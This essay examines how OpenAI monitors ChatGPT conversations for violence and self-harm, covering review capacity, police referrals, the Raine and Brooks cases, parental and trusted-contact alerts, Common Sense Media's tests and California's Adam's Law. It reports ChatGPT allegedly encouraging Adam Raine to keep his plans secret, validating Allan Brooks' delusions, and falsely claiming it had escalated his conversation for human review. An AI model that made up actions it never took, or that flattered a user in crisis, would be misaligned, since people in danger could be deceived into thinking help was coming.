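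Rotating reviewers between violent cases and duller ones, such as spam, would give them some relief but make it harder for them to build the experience that threat assessment requires. Shorter shifts and access to counselling avoid that problem, but they cost money and reduce the number of reviews each person completes. If experienced reviewers leave because the work is unbearable, the provider loses their judgement as well as their hours, and the remaining staff have more to read while they train the replacements.

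### Moving the queue to the police

A provider with too few reviewers could send more of its flags straight to the police. YouTube doesn't do this with hate speech. Alexander Rawle, its head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry that British authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported every instance it removed, and that nobody had asked it to, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Nicholas Moss, a barrister for the inquiry, openly doubted that police would not want the information.

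Both were partly right. Most hate speech isn't a plan to attack anyone, so YouTube's flags are a poor guide to how useful a chatbot provider's flags would be, and police might welcome a small number of the most serious conversations. But if nobody checks the reports first, police officers have to do it, and they know less about the conversations. If OpenAI forwarded all 13,080 weekly flags from the second classifier, police would have to find the 1,080 real ones.

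Investigations take up a lot of staff time even before anyone calls the police. Suppose OpenAI's specialists investigate 20 cases for every one they refer, and spend two hours on each. The 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 would then have taken 8,000 hours, the full-time work of about 15 people for three months. A team of 12 could not have done that, let alone cleared a backlog. If OpenAI has not hired many more investigators since its referrals rose, it may be spending less time on each case than before.

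The Southport case also shows that reporting someone may not prevent an attack. Axel Rudakubana had been referred to Prevent, the British government's anti-terrorism programme, three times before he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. According to LBC, the first phase of the inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped.

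## Self-harm and delusion: the conversations of Adam Raine and Allan Brooks

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about ending his life. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, was convinced for about three weeks, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. Neither planned to hurt anyone else, so OpenAI's procedure for violent users did not cover them.

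### What the Raine family alleges

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm between September 2024 and Adam's death. Of these, 181 scored above 50 per cent confidence and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

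Adam also uploaded photographs. According to the complaint, the system recognised injuries in pictures from March and early April, but it gave the last image, which showed his preparations a few hours before he died, a score of 0 per cent for self-harm. Anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood what that image showed.

The family says OpenAI stopped none of these conversations, although it could have ended them or sent messages for human review. As evidence, the complaint cites ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison is weak because such a refusal doesn't involve an employee either. A better argument is that OpenAI already had reviewers for threats against other people and could have extended their work to self-harm.

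The complaint presents the scores as records of OpenAI's monitoring, but it attributes the last one to the Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. The family's lawyers may therefore have run Adam's messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, not necessarily what the company's systems flagged at the time.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

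OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing".

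The 100 warnings may help OpenAI argue that it did not cause the death, but they make the lack of human review harder to defend. If the company is right, ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The argument about the terms has a similar weakness, because providers monitor conversations partly to find users who break the rules.

Outsiders cannot yet settle the dispute about what the conversations contain. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the conversations selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

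A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI on 30 January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists both the Raine case and one that Brooks brought. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the number could reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years.

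The court was still organising the litigation in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Why hundreds of flags may never open a case

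If the system scores each message separately, the twentieth flag in a week has no more effect than the first, and a provider could record all 377 flags without opening a case about Adam.

To open a review of an account, the provider needs a rule that combines the account's flags, such as sending it to a reviewer after ten flags in a week. On the complaint's figures, Adam would have been well below that number in December and at least double it by April. A rule based on single messages could also have worked if every score above 90 per cent had led to human review, but it would have depended on the classifier recognising the worst messages.

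The way the provider combines the scores also matters. Edelson PC puts Adam's use at more than 300 chats a day by April. If each chat was one message, he sent at least 2,100 a week, and the 20-odd flagged messages were about 1 per cent of them. An average score for the account could have looked harmless because it included all his homework questions. A count of flags would have shown the danger much more clearly.

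Counting flagged messages can also mislead, because messages from the same user aren't independent. Suppose a user sends 20 flagged messages, each with a 10 per cent chance of expressing real suicidal intent. The probability that at least one is sincere would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, if the chances were independent. But if the user is writing a play about a suicidal character, all 20 messages are probably fiction, and the classifier has made the same mistake 20 times. A person still has to read the messages to find out whether any are sincere.

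A running count is also more intrusive than a score that the provider soon discards, because it amounts to a record of the user's apparent mental health. The provider could limit this by deleting flags after a few weeks, but it would then miss a slow decline.

OpenAI also could not have relied on a stated date. In a chat that the complaint quotes, ChatGPT refers to a day in August that Adam had given for his death, but he died in April. If reviewers had ranked cases by stated date, they would have placed his deadline almost four months too late.

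### Long conversations

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the conversation grows. In its example, a user who first mentions suicidal intent gets a hotline number, but after many more messages gets an answer that breaks the company's rules.

The complaint cites test results that seem to show the same weakness. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5, a later model, includes results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o passed 100 per cent of single-prompt tests involving requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 per cent of those with several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

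Long conversations would be a problem even if the model's training did not degrade. If each reply has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 100 replies are all safe is 37 per cent. For 300 replies, it is about 5 per cent. A user who talks to a chatbot all day is therefore likely to see failures that rarely appear in a short test.

OpenAI's admission was about ChatGPT's replies, but long conversations are also harder to monitor. The message "I've decided, and thank you for everything" is alarming if the user has been writing about death, but not if they have been choosing a university. A classifier that is given only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases.

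One solution is to score each message together with everything before it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a system that does this to detect unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. A second language model scores every user message and every reply this way several times.

This takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 1,000 messages averaging 200 words, scoring each message alone requires processing 200,000 words, and scoring each one with all the earlier messages requires about 100 million. If the second model reads the conversation only after every fiftieth message, the total falls to 2.1 million words, but up to 49 messages, which might be a whole evening for a user in crisis, can then pass before it detects a change.

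If the monitoring covers one conversation at a time, it can also miss warning signs from a user's earlier chats. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and later started another. By February 2026, it had developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Such tests may improve ChatGPT's replies, but they don't identify which users need a reviewer's attention.

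### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, this meant 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people may belong to both groups.

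OpenAI described such conversations as extremely rare. That is true as a share of all conversations, but it is a strange description when more than a million people are having them. By February 2026 ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users. If the share had stayed the same, 1.35 million of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These figures come from OpenAI's own detection methods, and nobody outside the company can check them. According to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has warned that AI companies tend to publish information that suggests they have the problem under control. The October post does report a fall of 65 to 80 per cent in unsatisfactory replies, but the estimate of 1.2 million people is unflattering, and it leaves out anyone who only hinted at suicide.

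Reviewing them all would mean opening about two new cases every second, day and night. By the same calculation as for threats of violence, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers, even if its classifier never flagged a harmless user. If the reviewers then judged only 1 per cent of these people to be in immediate danger, OpenAI would have to find help for 12,000 people a week, in many countries and often without knowing where they lived.

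Most of the 1.2 million will not die by suicide soon. The World Health Organization estimates that a little over 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At the same rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs that week, they would be roughly one in 860 of the people OpenAI identified. Many of the rest would still need help, unlike most harmless users flagged for violence.

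### The dispute over referrals

OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Families who have lost children find this hard to accept. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that at about 2.10 a.m. on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. He died 23 days later. "I was asleep in the same house," his mother said, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

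Some people in danger also want somebody to find out. The Raine complaint quotes a message from Adam saying he wanted his family to discover his plans and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep them hidden. It is hard to argue that confidentiality served his wishes at that moment, although he might not have wanted police to come to the house.

Police visits can be dangerous. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

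OpenAI was not involved in that call, so the case is evidence about police visits rather than referrals by chatbot providers. It also offers an argument for sharing information. Taylor had told ChatGPT the same day that he planned violence and expected to die in a confrontation with police. Officers who knew this might have kept their distance and waited for a mental health team, or they might have arrived more frightened and fired sooner.

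Referrals could also stop people from confiding in the chatbot. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3 per cent of the chatbot users interviewed said, unprompted, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and relied on users' own accounts. Still, if even a small fraction of ChatGPT's users benefit in this way, driving them away would lead to deaths.

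Suppose OpenAI refers 500 people a week to the police and saves ten of them. If 5 per cent of the 1.2 million respond by hiding their feelings, 60,000 people lose whatever help the conversations gave them. If more than one in 6,000 of them dies as a result, the policy does more harm than good, and nobody would be able to identify the people who died because of it.

This calculation assumes that the conversations help. If a chatbot encourages people to keep their plans secret, as the Raine family alleges, some of the 60,000 would be safer without it. Opponents of referral therefore need to show that chatbots respond well to suicidal users, especially in long conversations, where OpenAI has admitted its safeguards are weakest.

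Privacy is also a much weaker objection to human review than to involving the police. A trained employee could read the most serious cases and offer the user a conversation with a crisis counsellor, without sending anyone to their home. The user would lose some privacy but still control what happened next. OpenAI has instead concentrated on alerts to parents and trusted contacts. It introduced the alerts to parents first, five months after Adam's death.

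Police referral would then be a last resort for people who seemed to be attempting suicide and whom nobody else could reach in time. This would exclude nearly all of the 1.2 million. It would also have excluded Adam for most of the months in which the flags were accumulating. A counsellor or a parent would have been far more useful to him then than a police officer.

### Facebook's suicide alerts

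Facebook had announced a similar system in November 2017, in which software would scan posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent, including worried comments from friends. Trained employees reviewed what the software found and contacted emergency services if they thought someone was in imminent danger. Facebook left out the European Union, where privacy law was stricter.

The company said at the launch that this detection had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year, or roughly ten a day. Facebook had more than two billion users at the time, so its reviewers must have made these calls for only a tiny share of the people who wrote about suicide. The figure shows that a provider can make such referrals without overwhelming the police, but it doesn't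 show how many of the 3,500 were in danger or how many survived because of the call.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, complained that outsiders could not tell what the software was detecting or whether Facebook's response suited the risk. Mason Marks, a health law scholar, argued that predicting suicide in this way amounted to practising medicine and should be regulated similarly. He also warned that police visits could lead to unnecessary confinement or violence. *The New York Times* found one case where a woman told an officer she was not suicidal, and he told her she had to go to hospital anyway, voluntarily or in custody.

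A Facebook post usually has an audience, so a friend who sees it can phone or visit the person who wrote it, but nobody else sees a conversation with ChatGPT. Users can reasonably expect more privacy there, which makes a referral a greater intrusion, but the provider may also be the only one able to know that something is wrong. Facebook's experience is therefore more useful for predicting the consequences of referral than for deciding whether OpenAI should adopt it. Even for predicting consequences it is of limited use, because Facebook never published them in any detail.

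### The review that ChatGPT invented

Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times.

The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks came to think that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks neglected food and sleep and emailed safety officials across North America. Google's chatbot, Gemini, eventually helped him see that none of it was true.

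Brooks then tried to report what had happened so that OpenAI could protect other users. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another itself. It also described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

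ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not send a conversation for human review or see the system that flags conversations to OpenAI. Adler, who later studied the whole transcript, had worked at the company for four years and knew this. But ChatGPT made the claims so insistently that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained a new ability, and the company confirmed that it had not.

A language model can produce such a claim because it has learned how customer service staff reply to complaints. One of OpenAI's classifiers might even have flagged the conversation, but ChatGPT would have had no access to the flag.

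Adler also tested whether OpenAI's own tools could have detected the problem by applying classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to a sample of about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They classed more than 85 per cent as showing unwavering agreement with him and more than 90 per cent as affirming his uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect this excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

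The percentages are high, but they would be more useful alongside figures for ordinary conversations. If the same classifiers also marked 60 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to people planning a wedding, they would flag a great many users who are well, and a provider would have to combine them with other signs, such as the length of the sessions or the user's claims about saving the world.

The results suggest that a provider should score the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. Brooks had no plan to hurt himself or anyone else, so a classifier for violence or self-harm might have found little in what he wrote, and the more obvious pattern was in ChatGPT's replies. If the chatbot is causing the problem, the provider can often correct it, for example by ending the session or moving the conversation to a different model, without a reviewer having to judge the user's state of mind.

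Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, the replies were largely generic or misdirected, with advice about changing ChatGPT's personalisation settings, and staff did not escalate the case to the Trust and Safety team, which deals with harmful uses of the service.

This failure is harder to excuse than a missed flag because Brooks had identified himself and explained what was wrong. OpenAI didn't need a classifier to find him among hundreds of millions of users. Adler recommends staffing support teams with people who know how to handle such reports. A simpler first step would be to let every support worker send messages that describe psychological harm directly to the safety team.

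It is unclear whether later models still falsely claim to have escalated conversations. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress by directing users to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks. None of these changes would necessarily stop ChatGPT from making such claims.

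OpenAI could test for this fairly easily. Staff could ask each new model, late in a long conversation, to report a problem to the company, and count how often it claims to have done so. The test has become more important since OpenAI introduced alerts to parents and other contacts, because users can no longer assume that a chatbot's claim to have notified someone is false. A suicidal person who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

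## Alerts to parents and trusted contacts after human review

OpenAI can tell a parent that a teenager may be in danger only if the two have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team of specially trained people reviews the case when automated systems detect signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out.

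OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that some alerts would be false alarms, and said it preferred these to staying silent. Most mistaken alerts will cause a family no more than brief awkwardness. For example, a girl who has been asking about Sylvia Plath's death for an English essay can explain the alert by showing her mother the essay.

### What the parent is told

According to OpenAI's current guide, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an alert to a parent contains a brief description of the type of concern, information about any account deactivation, and sources of support. The parent can't check the conversation, because the alert never includes it and OpenAI's support staff won't provide the transcript. This protects the privacy of a boy who has told ChatGPT that he is hurting himself, but also that he is gay or what he thinks of his father.

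Reviewers now also look for signs of disordered eating, and OpenAI notifies parents when it deactivates an account over violence. According to the guide, a person reviews the case before OpenAI sends an alert about self-harm or disordered eating, but the process for deactivations may differ.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment Common Sense Media published on 7 October 2026, quotes two alerts that its testers received. One began "We recently detected a prompt from your child" and mentioned suicide or self-harm. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation. A father who reads such an email at work can't tell whether his son wrote the message ten minutes ago or last night, which makes it harder to decide whether to drive to the school. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing about what the boy wrote.

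### If no parent answers

OpenAI aims to send an alert within an hour, according to Common Sense Media. The guide for parents gives no time limit and warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring. An hour would be much shorter than the months-long backlog a former investigator described for other flagged conversations, but it could still be too slow for a teenager who has already begun to self-harm.

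At the launch in September 2025, OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. More than a year later, the guide contains no rule for this situation. It advises parents to call emergency services themselves, which doesn't help if they haven't seen the alert.

A rule would have to define "unable to reach." OpenAI can tell that it has sent a text message, but a parent asleep in the next room may not read it until morning. The company could ask parents to confirm that they have seen the alert, and phone those who don't respond within 15 minutes. It can't alert the other parent, because each teenager can link to only one parent at a time. Calling an ambulance would be the last resort, and OpenAI would need an address to send it to.

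### Trusted contacts for adults

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults something similar. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept within a week. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

If a person declines an invitation to be a trusted contact, the user learns only that the person can't take part at the moment, which could also mean that the person never answered. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the same user cannot invite someone again after they have actively declined. A former partner, for example, can therefore refuse without explaining why or facing repeated requests.

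When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact first. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI says it aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice with no chat details. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample notice stating that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern".

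The warning to the user makes this feature unusual. OpenAI promises that a conversation will not go to human review under this feature unless the user receives the warning. An adult with a trusted contact has agreed to the arrangement, chosen who will be alerted, and gets some notice before an alert is sent.

The trusted contact feature seems to cover less than it did at launch, or at least OpenAI now describes it more narrowly. In May, OpenAI referred to self-harm in general, but the current help page refers only to suicide. Someone who cuts herself but has no wish to die therefore has less reason to expect an alert under the current description. Shared workspaces, such as business and university accounts, don't have the feature, so a student may have a trusted contact on her personal account but not on the account she uses for coursework.

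### How many alerts Common Sense Media received

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and study features for users it believes are aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Only some of the testing covered the alerts.

Common Sense Media received four alerts in total, all from two accounts that its testers had used for weeks. The Los Angeles Times mistakenly attributed the "handful of alerts" to more than a dozen new accounts, which produced none.

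| Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new, free accounts | Conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | None | – |
| One paid account for a 13-year-old, before the launch | 990 prompts, 541 of which called for crisis resources | Two | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
| Another paid account for a 13-year-old, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for crisis resources | Two | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

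The testers used the new accounts to play four teenagers in crises over suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Each teenager mentioned the crisis explicitly within the first few messages. Every account was linked to a parent before the conversation started.

Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, the system might have caught a case like Adam Raine's, but it would send no alert about a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after two years of using ChatGPT for homework. OpenAI needs one rule for warning signs that build up over time and another for a single alarming conversation.

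The evidence for a history rule is weak, however, because the older accounts also had far more chances to trigger an alert. After the launch, 251 crisis prompts led to two alerts, or about one for every 125. If each such prompt had the same small chance of causing an alert, an account that sent 20 of them would get one about 15 per cent of the time, and 13 such accounts would all get none about one time in eight. The difference could therefore come from chance and the number of prompts, without a history rule. The older accounts were also paid and the new ones free, which is another possible cause.

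Nobody outside OpenAI knows at which stage the process failed for the new accounts, and each possible failure would need a different fix. The classifiers may have missed the messages, or reviewers may have read them and decided against an alert. On the older accounts, a reviewer may have guessed that a 13-year-old with symptoms of 13 different clinical conditions was a tester.

### OpenAI's reply

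OpenAI's objection that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were active seems to be based on a delay after accounts are linked. The company told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and it later added a warning to its guide that the wait may be "up to a few hours". Common Sense Media found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation.

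The objection holds for the accounts linked for less than three hours, since the lack of alerts from them isn't evidence of how well the system works. The strength of the remaining evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for longer, which Common Sense Media doesn't report. If OpenAI sent alerts for half of such conversations, the chance of getting none would be about one in 8,000 if all 13 accounts had been linked long enough, but one in 16 if only four had.

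The delay can't explain the results from the two older accounts, which the testers used for weeks, but it is also a problem in itself. A mother who links the accounts because her daughter frightened her may assume that OpenAI will warn her from then on. OpenAI should tell her when the alerts start working.

In November 2025, OpenAI defended itself against an earlier Common Sense Media assessment by citing its "industry-leading parental notifications", Education Week (2025) reported. If that description is accurate, OpenAI could show it by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

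Common Sense Media and OpenAI both have a stake in the findings. Common Sense Media sponsored the California law on chatbots and children that OpenAI endorsed, and it advised OpenAI on the original parental controls. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. It isn't clear whether these ties would make the verdict harsher or more lenient.

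A fairly simple test could settle the dispute. Testers would link all the accounts at least a day in advance and have OpenAI confirm that the alerts were active. One group of accounts would have no history, another a few months of homework chats, and a third earlier conversations about self-harm. Each group would include free and paid accounts. Testers would hold the same crisis conversation on every account at the same time of day. If only the accounts with earlier self-harm conversations produced alerts, Common Sense Media would be right about the cause. If most of the accounts with no history did too, its test probably failed because of the three-hour wait.

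The testers would also need a comparison group of sad but harmless conversations, such as ones about a breakup or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, because otherwise a system that alerted every parent would pass. They should wait several days before counting the alerts, since one of the alerts took three days. Afterwards, OpenAI would have to disclose which conversations its classifiers had flagged and when a reviewer opened each one. The reviewers shouldn't know about the test, although this means they would spend some time on invented crises.

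### Missed crisis referrals

Common Sense Media also checked whether ChatGPT directed teenagers in crisis to professional help. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. After the launch, ChatGPT offered a resource in 74 per cent of its replies to those prompts and failed to do so in about 52 replies. OpenAI's objection about linked accounts does not apply to this figure, because the referrals appear in the chat itself.

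The headline figure slightly understates ChatGPT's performance, because advice to talk to a trusted adult didn't count as a resource, and ChatGPT gave that advice in 94 per cent of the replies. It also did better where the danger was clearest, offering a resource in 88 per cent of cases involving suicide or self-harm. But the share of those replies that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent after the launch, and for depression it fell from 63 to 3 per cent.

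The new teen features may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. More referrals also wouldn't always be better. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one, and teenagers who see a hotline number whenever they mention an everyday problem like lost homework may stop noticing it.

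### Adam's Law

California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, will require some alerts to parents from July 2027. It became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), and covers "companion chatbots". The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the legislators who wrote the law, says the law's requirements include notifying a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

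The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is weaker than that. A provider that allows children to use its chatbot must give them timely referrals to a crisis service. If the provider determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, it must notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, give the child an easy way to connect directly to a crisis helpline, or do both. A provider could therefore comply with this part of the law without alerting a parent.

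The duty also begins only once the provider "determines" that there is such a threat, so a conversation that its classifiers miss does not trigger the duty. Prosecutors could still argue that the company failed to take reasonable measures against a known risk, but a missing alert alone would not prove a violation. Based on Common Sense Media's evidence, the missed referrals look like the bigger legal problem for OpenAI, because the law requires referrals whether or not anyone has linked a parent's account.

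The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft describes a stricter duty to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of the account showing a substantial risk of harm. Twelve hours is far too long in an emergency, but a parent or judge could have checked whether the deadline was met. The later wording, "as soon as practicable", is open to argument, although a three-day delay would be hard to defend under either.

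If a provider knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, including harm caused by a missing referral.

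### When an alert puts the teenager in danger

The testers played several teenagers, including Amara, a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. In her script, she warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media divided the new accounts evenly among its four characters, so about a quarter of the missing alerts would have gone to him.

In Amara's case, sending no alert may have been the right decision, provided that somebody offered her other help. OpenAI's reviewers very probably did not make that judgement, since the other three characters' accounts got no alerts either. But the test counted the lack of an alert as a failure for all four characters, so a system that alerted every parent would have scored perfectly while putting Amara at risk.

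Adam's Law makes an exception for such cases by requiring notice to a parent only if it "does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child". Read strictly, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a reviewer who knows nothing about a family can never rule out the risk. A cautious provider might stop alerting parents and offer the helpline every time. The separate duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm doesn't repeat the exception, even though an abusive father may be just as dangerous then.

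OpenAI's guide for parents mentions no exception for dangerous homes. A reviewer who reads Amara's warning can presumably hold the alert back, but many teenagers would not think to mention their father's violence in a conversation about an eating disorder. They may not know an alert is possible. On one linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact her parents. A teenager who believes that may disclose much more than she would want her father to hear, even in a vague email.

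From July 2027, providers in California will have to tell children with linked accounts, in clear language, that a parent may be notified, and tell them again when one is. The second notice would be more useful if it came before the alert, as it does for adults with a trusted contact. The teenager could then explain why that parent should not be told. Some teenagers would lie to stop an alert only because it embarrassed them. OpenAI could reduce the harm from such lies by sending the alert to a different adult when a teenager objects, instead of cancelling it.

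Teenagers currently can't choose an adult other than a parent to receive alerts, because OpenAI lets only adult users name a trusted contact. A 17-year-old who wants OpenAI to alert her aunt has to wait until she turns 18. Letting teenagers name a second person would help those whose parents are violent or don't answer their phones. It would need safeguards, since a teenager might choose an adult who was exploiting her. A school counsellor would be a safer choice than someone she met online, though counsellors may have a legal duty to report what they learn.

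### Teenagers with no linked parent

A teenager can refuse the link, and may have good reasons to. She still gets the other protections of ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI will not alert anyone at home. If one teenager in ten has a linked parent, even a perfect alert system will miss nine in ten of those in danger. Common Sense Media says in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that experience with social media suggests most families don't benefit from parental controls, because people don't understand or adopt them.

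Consumer Reports quotes an expert who objects that such controls leave the burden on parents. Parents have to know the feature exists and persuade their child to accept it. Those who already talk to their children about what they do online are probably the most likely to do this, so the alerts may reach the families that need them least.

Other teenagers tell ChatGPT that they are adults. OpenAI tries to identify them from what they discuss and when they use the service. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this. A parent who saw those replies could easily assume that the protections were on. In Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI’s “ChatGPT for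 Teens” Is an “Unsafe” Mess, Testing Finds* (2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thinks parents who trust the announcements will expect the chatbot to alert them if their child is in trouble.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI either to find a way to help unlinked teenagers or to require linking to use ChatGPT. Compulsory linking would make it possible for more parents to receive an alert. It would also force a teenager like Amara to choose between linking to her father and giving up the service, and many in her position would claim to be adults or use another chatbot. A direct connection to a crisis helpline would be better for them because it doesn't depend on a parent. OpenAI has published no plan for a teenager who won't call a helpline, beyond what ChatGPT can persuade her to do.

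## The Florida stalking case: a report to the FBI and its cost in privacy

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, told ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, sheriff's deputies arrested him on 29 May, and he pleaded guilty in August. His case is one of the best arguments so far for reporting users to law enforcement, because police found evidence against him outside the chats.

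### The messages and the arrest

The 21-year-old woman ended their six-month relationship in March. She did it by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. According to IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, Zhou told ChatGPT about her interests, the places she went and his jealousy of other men. He then began to describe rape, murder and suicide, and wrote, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month." In one plan, he would wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her if she turned him down. By May he was also threatening her family.

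Unlike most threats, Zhou's included a victim, a place, a weapon and a deadline, so his messages would probably have met even the stricter test that OpenAI published in August 2025.

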